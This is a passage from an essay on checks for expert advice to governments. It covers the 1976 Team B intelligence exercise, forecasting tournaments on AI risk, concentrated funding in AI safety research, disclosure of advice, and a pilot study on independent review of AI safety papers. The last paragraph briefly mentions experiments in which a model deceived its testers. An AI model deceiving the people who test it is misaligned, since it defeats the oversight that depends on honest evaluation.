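A government can also give a rival team the same evidence and ask for a separate answer. The United States tried this in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members included Edward Teller, believed that official estimates understated Soviet progress on nuclear weapons. In 1975 William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put off the board's request for a rival estimate, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. Three outside panels, known together as Team B, studied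 the secret data. Two worked on technical questions and the third on what Soviet leaders wanted.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called outside review legitimate and praised the technical panels, which had a real exchange with the government's analysts. It was much harsher about the panel on Soviet objectives. Board members had helped to choose the teams, and everyone on this one held similar views, so the committee considered its outcome predetermined. The panel spent much of its effort criticising old estimates when it was supposed to be writing new ones. The intelligence agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with eminent outsiders.

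The senators left open whose estimates were right, but Raymond Garthoff, who had taken part in the arms talks with Moscow, later addressed the question in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The official estimates had contained serious errors. In early 1960, for instance, analysts expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. Americans worried mainly about missiles that could reach America and assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities.

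Team B mostly erred in the opposite direction. Its report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), forecast perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the Soviet Union had 235. The Soviet air force used the Backfire for regional missions, as the CIA had expected, rather than for attacks on the United States. Garthoff concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

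Other assessments of Team B are more favourable. A declassified CIA memo, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, agreed that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet motives, though it called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B criticised still affect American assessments. These views are compatible with Garthoff's figures, because a critic can find a real flaw in the reasoning behind an estimate and still produce a worse one.

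A competing team can catch a mistaken interpretation that all the insiders share. But it provides the protection described in the five-government model only if its errors don't depend on what the people who appointed it want. The senators therefore wanted future panels to represent a broad range of opinion and to be supervised more closely.

Even a well-chosen second team duplicates expensive work and lets more people know the secrets. Garbled, one-sided details of the 1976 exercise reached the newspapers. A second team also gives leaders a way to avoid accepting a first answer they dislike. Senator Gary Hart thought this was the purpose of the 1976 exercise from the start, and called it "camouflage for a political effort" to produce bleaker estimates.

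### Making AI forecasters disagree on paper

If both sides of a disagreement record predictions and later check them against events, nobody has to decide in advance which side is right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

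Neither side changed its view much. On average, learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The result was disappointing, but it gives outsiders an advance record of what each side would count as evidence, which they usually lack.

The institute's earlier forecasting tournament, in 2022, shows a limit of the method. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups had spent months arguing with each other, yet both put the chance far too low.

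Structured disagreement can therefore expose one side's overconfidence about events in the near future, but it cannot reveal an error that both sides share or settle a question about 2100. It takes only some months of part-time work by a few dozen people, but officials may quote a figure like 20 per cent as though somebody had measured it. Who funds the work also matters, and the institute depends mainly on Coefficient Giving.

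### Funding, disclosure and outside review

Varied funding could support work on questions that nobody studies because the main donors find them uninteresting. Transformer gives a possible example of the opposite problem, a rush into one subject. Many young researchers have gone into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called this "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Even if Hendrycks is wrong about the research, one mistaken enthusiasm can occupy a large share of the researchers in a field with few large donors. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alternatives.

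The case for varied funding rests more on argument than on measurement, and groups with separate funding can still hold the same opinions. The IMF and the Federal Reserve had different budgets but missed the same risks. Having more donors also means more grant applications and some overlapping projects, and a new donor may know less about the subject than the old one.

Disclosure helps officials avoid double counting, because an official who can see that three reports rest on the same model or expert can treat them as one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* proposed in November 2025 that governments routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups during an emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security. It also proposed a register of experts willing to serve, which would help officials look beyond people they already know.

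A register does little harm. Publishing minutes may do more, because experts speak less freely when strangers will read their words, and some will face abuse. The inquiry also wanted members of advisory groups to get advice on their personal and online security. The attacks of 2026 showed that opponents can use a list of connections to dismiss advice they have not read. Disclosure also corrects errors only if somebody reads what the experts disclosed and acts on it.

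Outside review is the most direct check on whether a finding is true, and AI safety research seems to have little of it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a pilot study by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, examined ten papers. Nine discussed their own limits or remaining risks in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Only Navaie coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

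Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, and a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. It has four levels of disclosure, since some results would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full. In a trial on eight papers, raters using the scheme mostly agreed with one another. This shows that people can apply the code consistently, but not yet that it leads to better research. Navaie does not claim that a high score makes an AI system safe.

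Such review could catch a result that depends on one team's set-up or on a lucky run. The second team needs time, computing power and access to the model, and a company may refuse that access. A laboratory that is the only one to adopt the code will publish later than its rivals, so Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem that institutions would have to solve. A funder could solve it by requiring the same checks for every grant.

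The code covers research claims, which are only part of the advice a minister receives. A second laboratory can confirm that a model deceived its testers in an experiment, but this does not show whether deception deserves more of a government's attention than fraud or job losses. The minister needs advisers who did not choose the experiment to help judge that.
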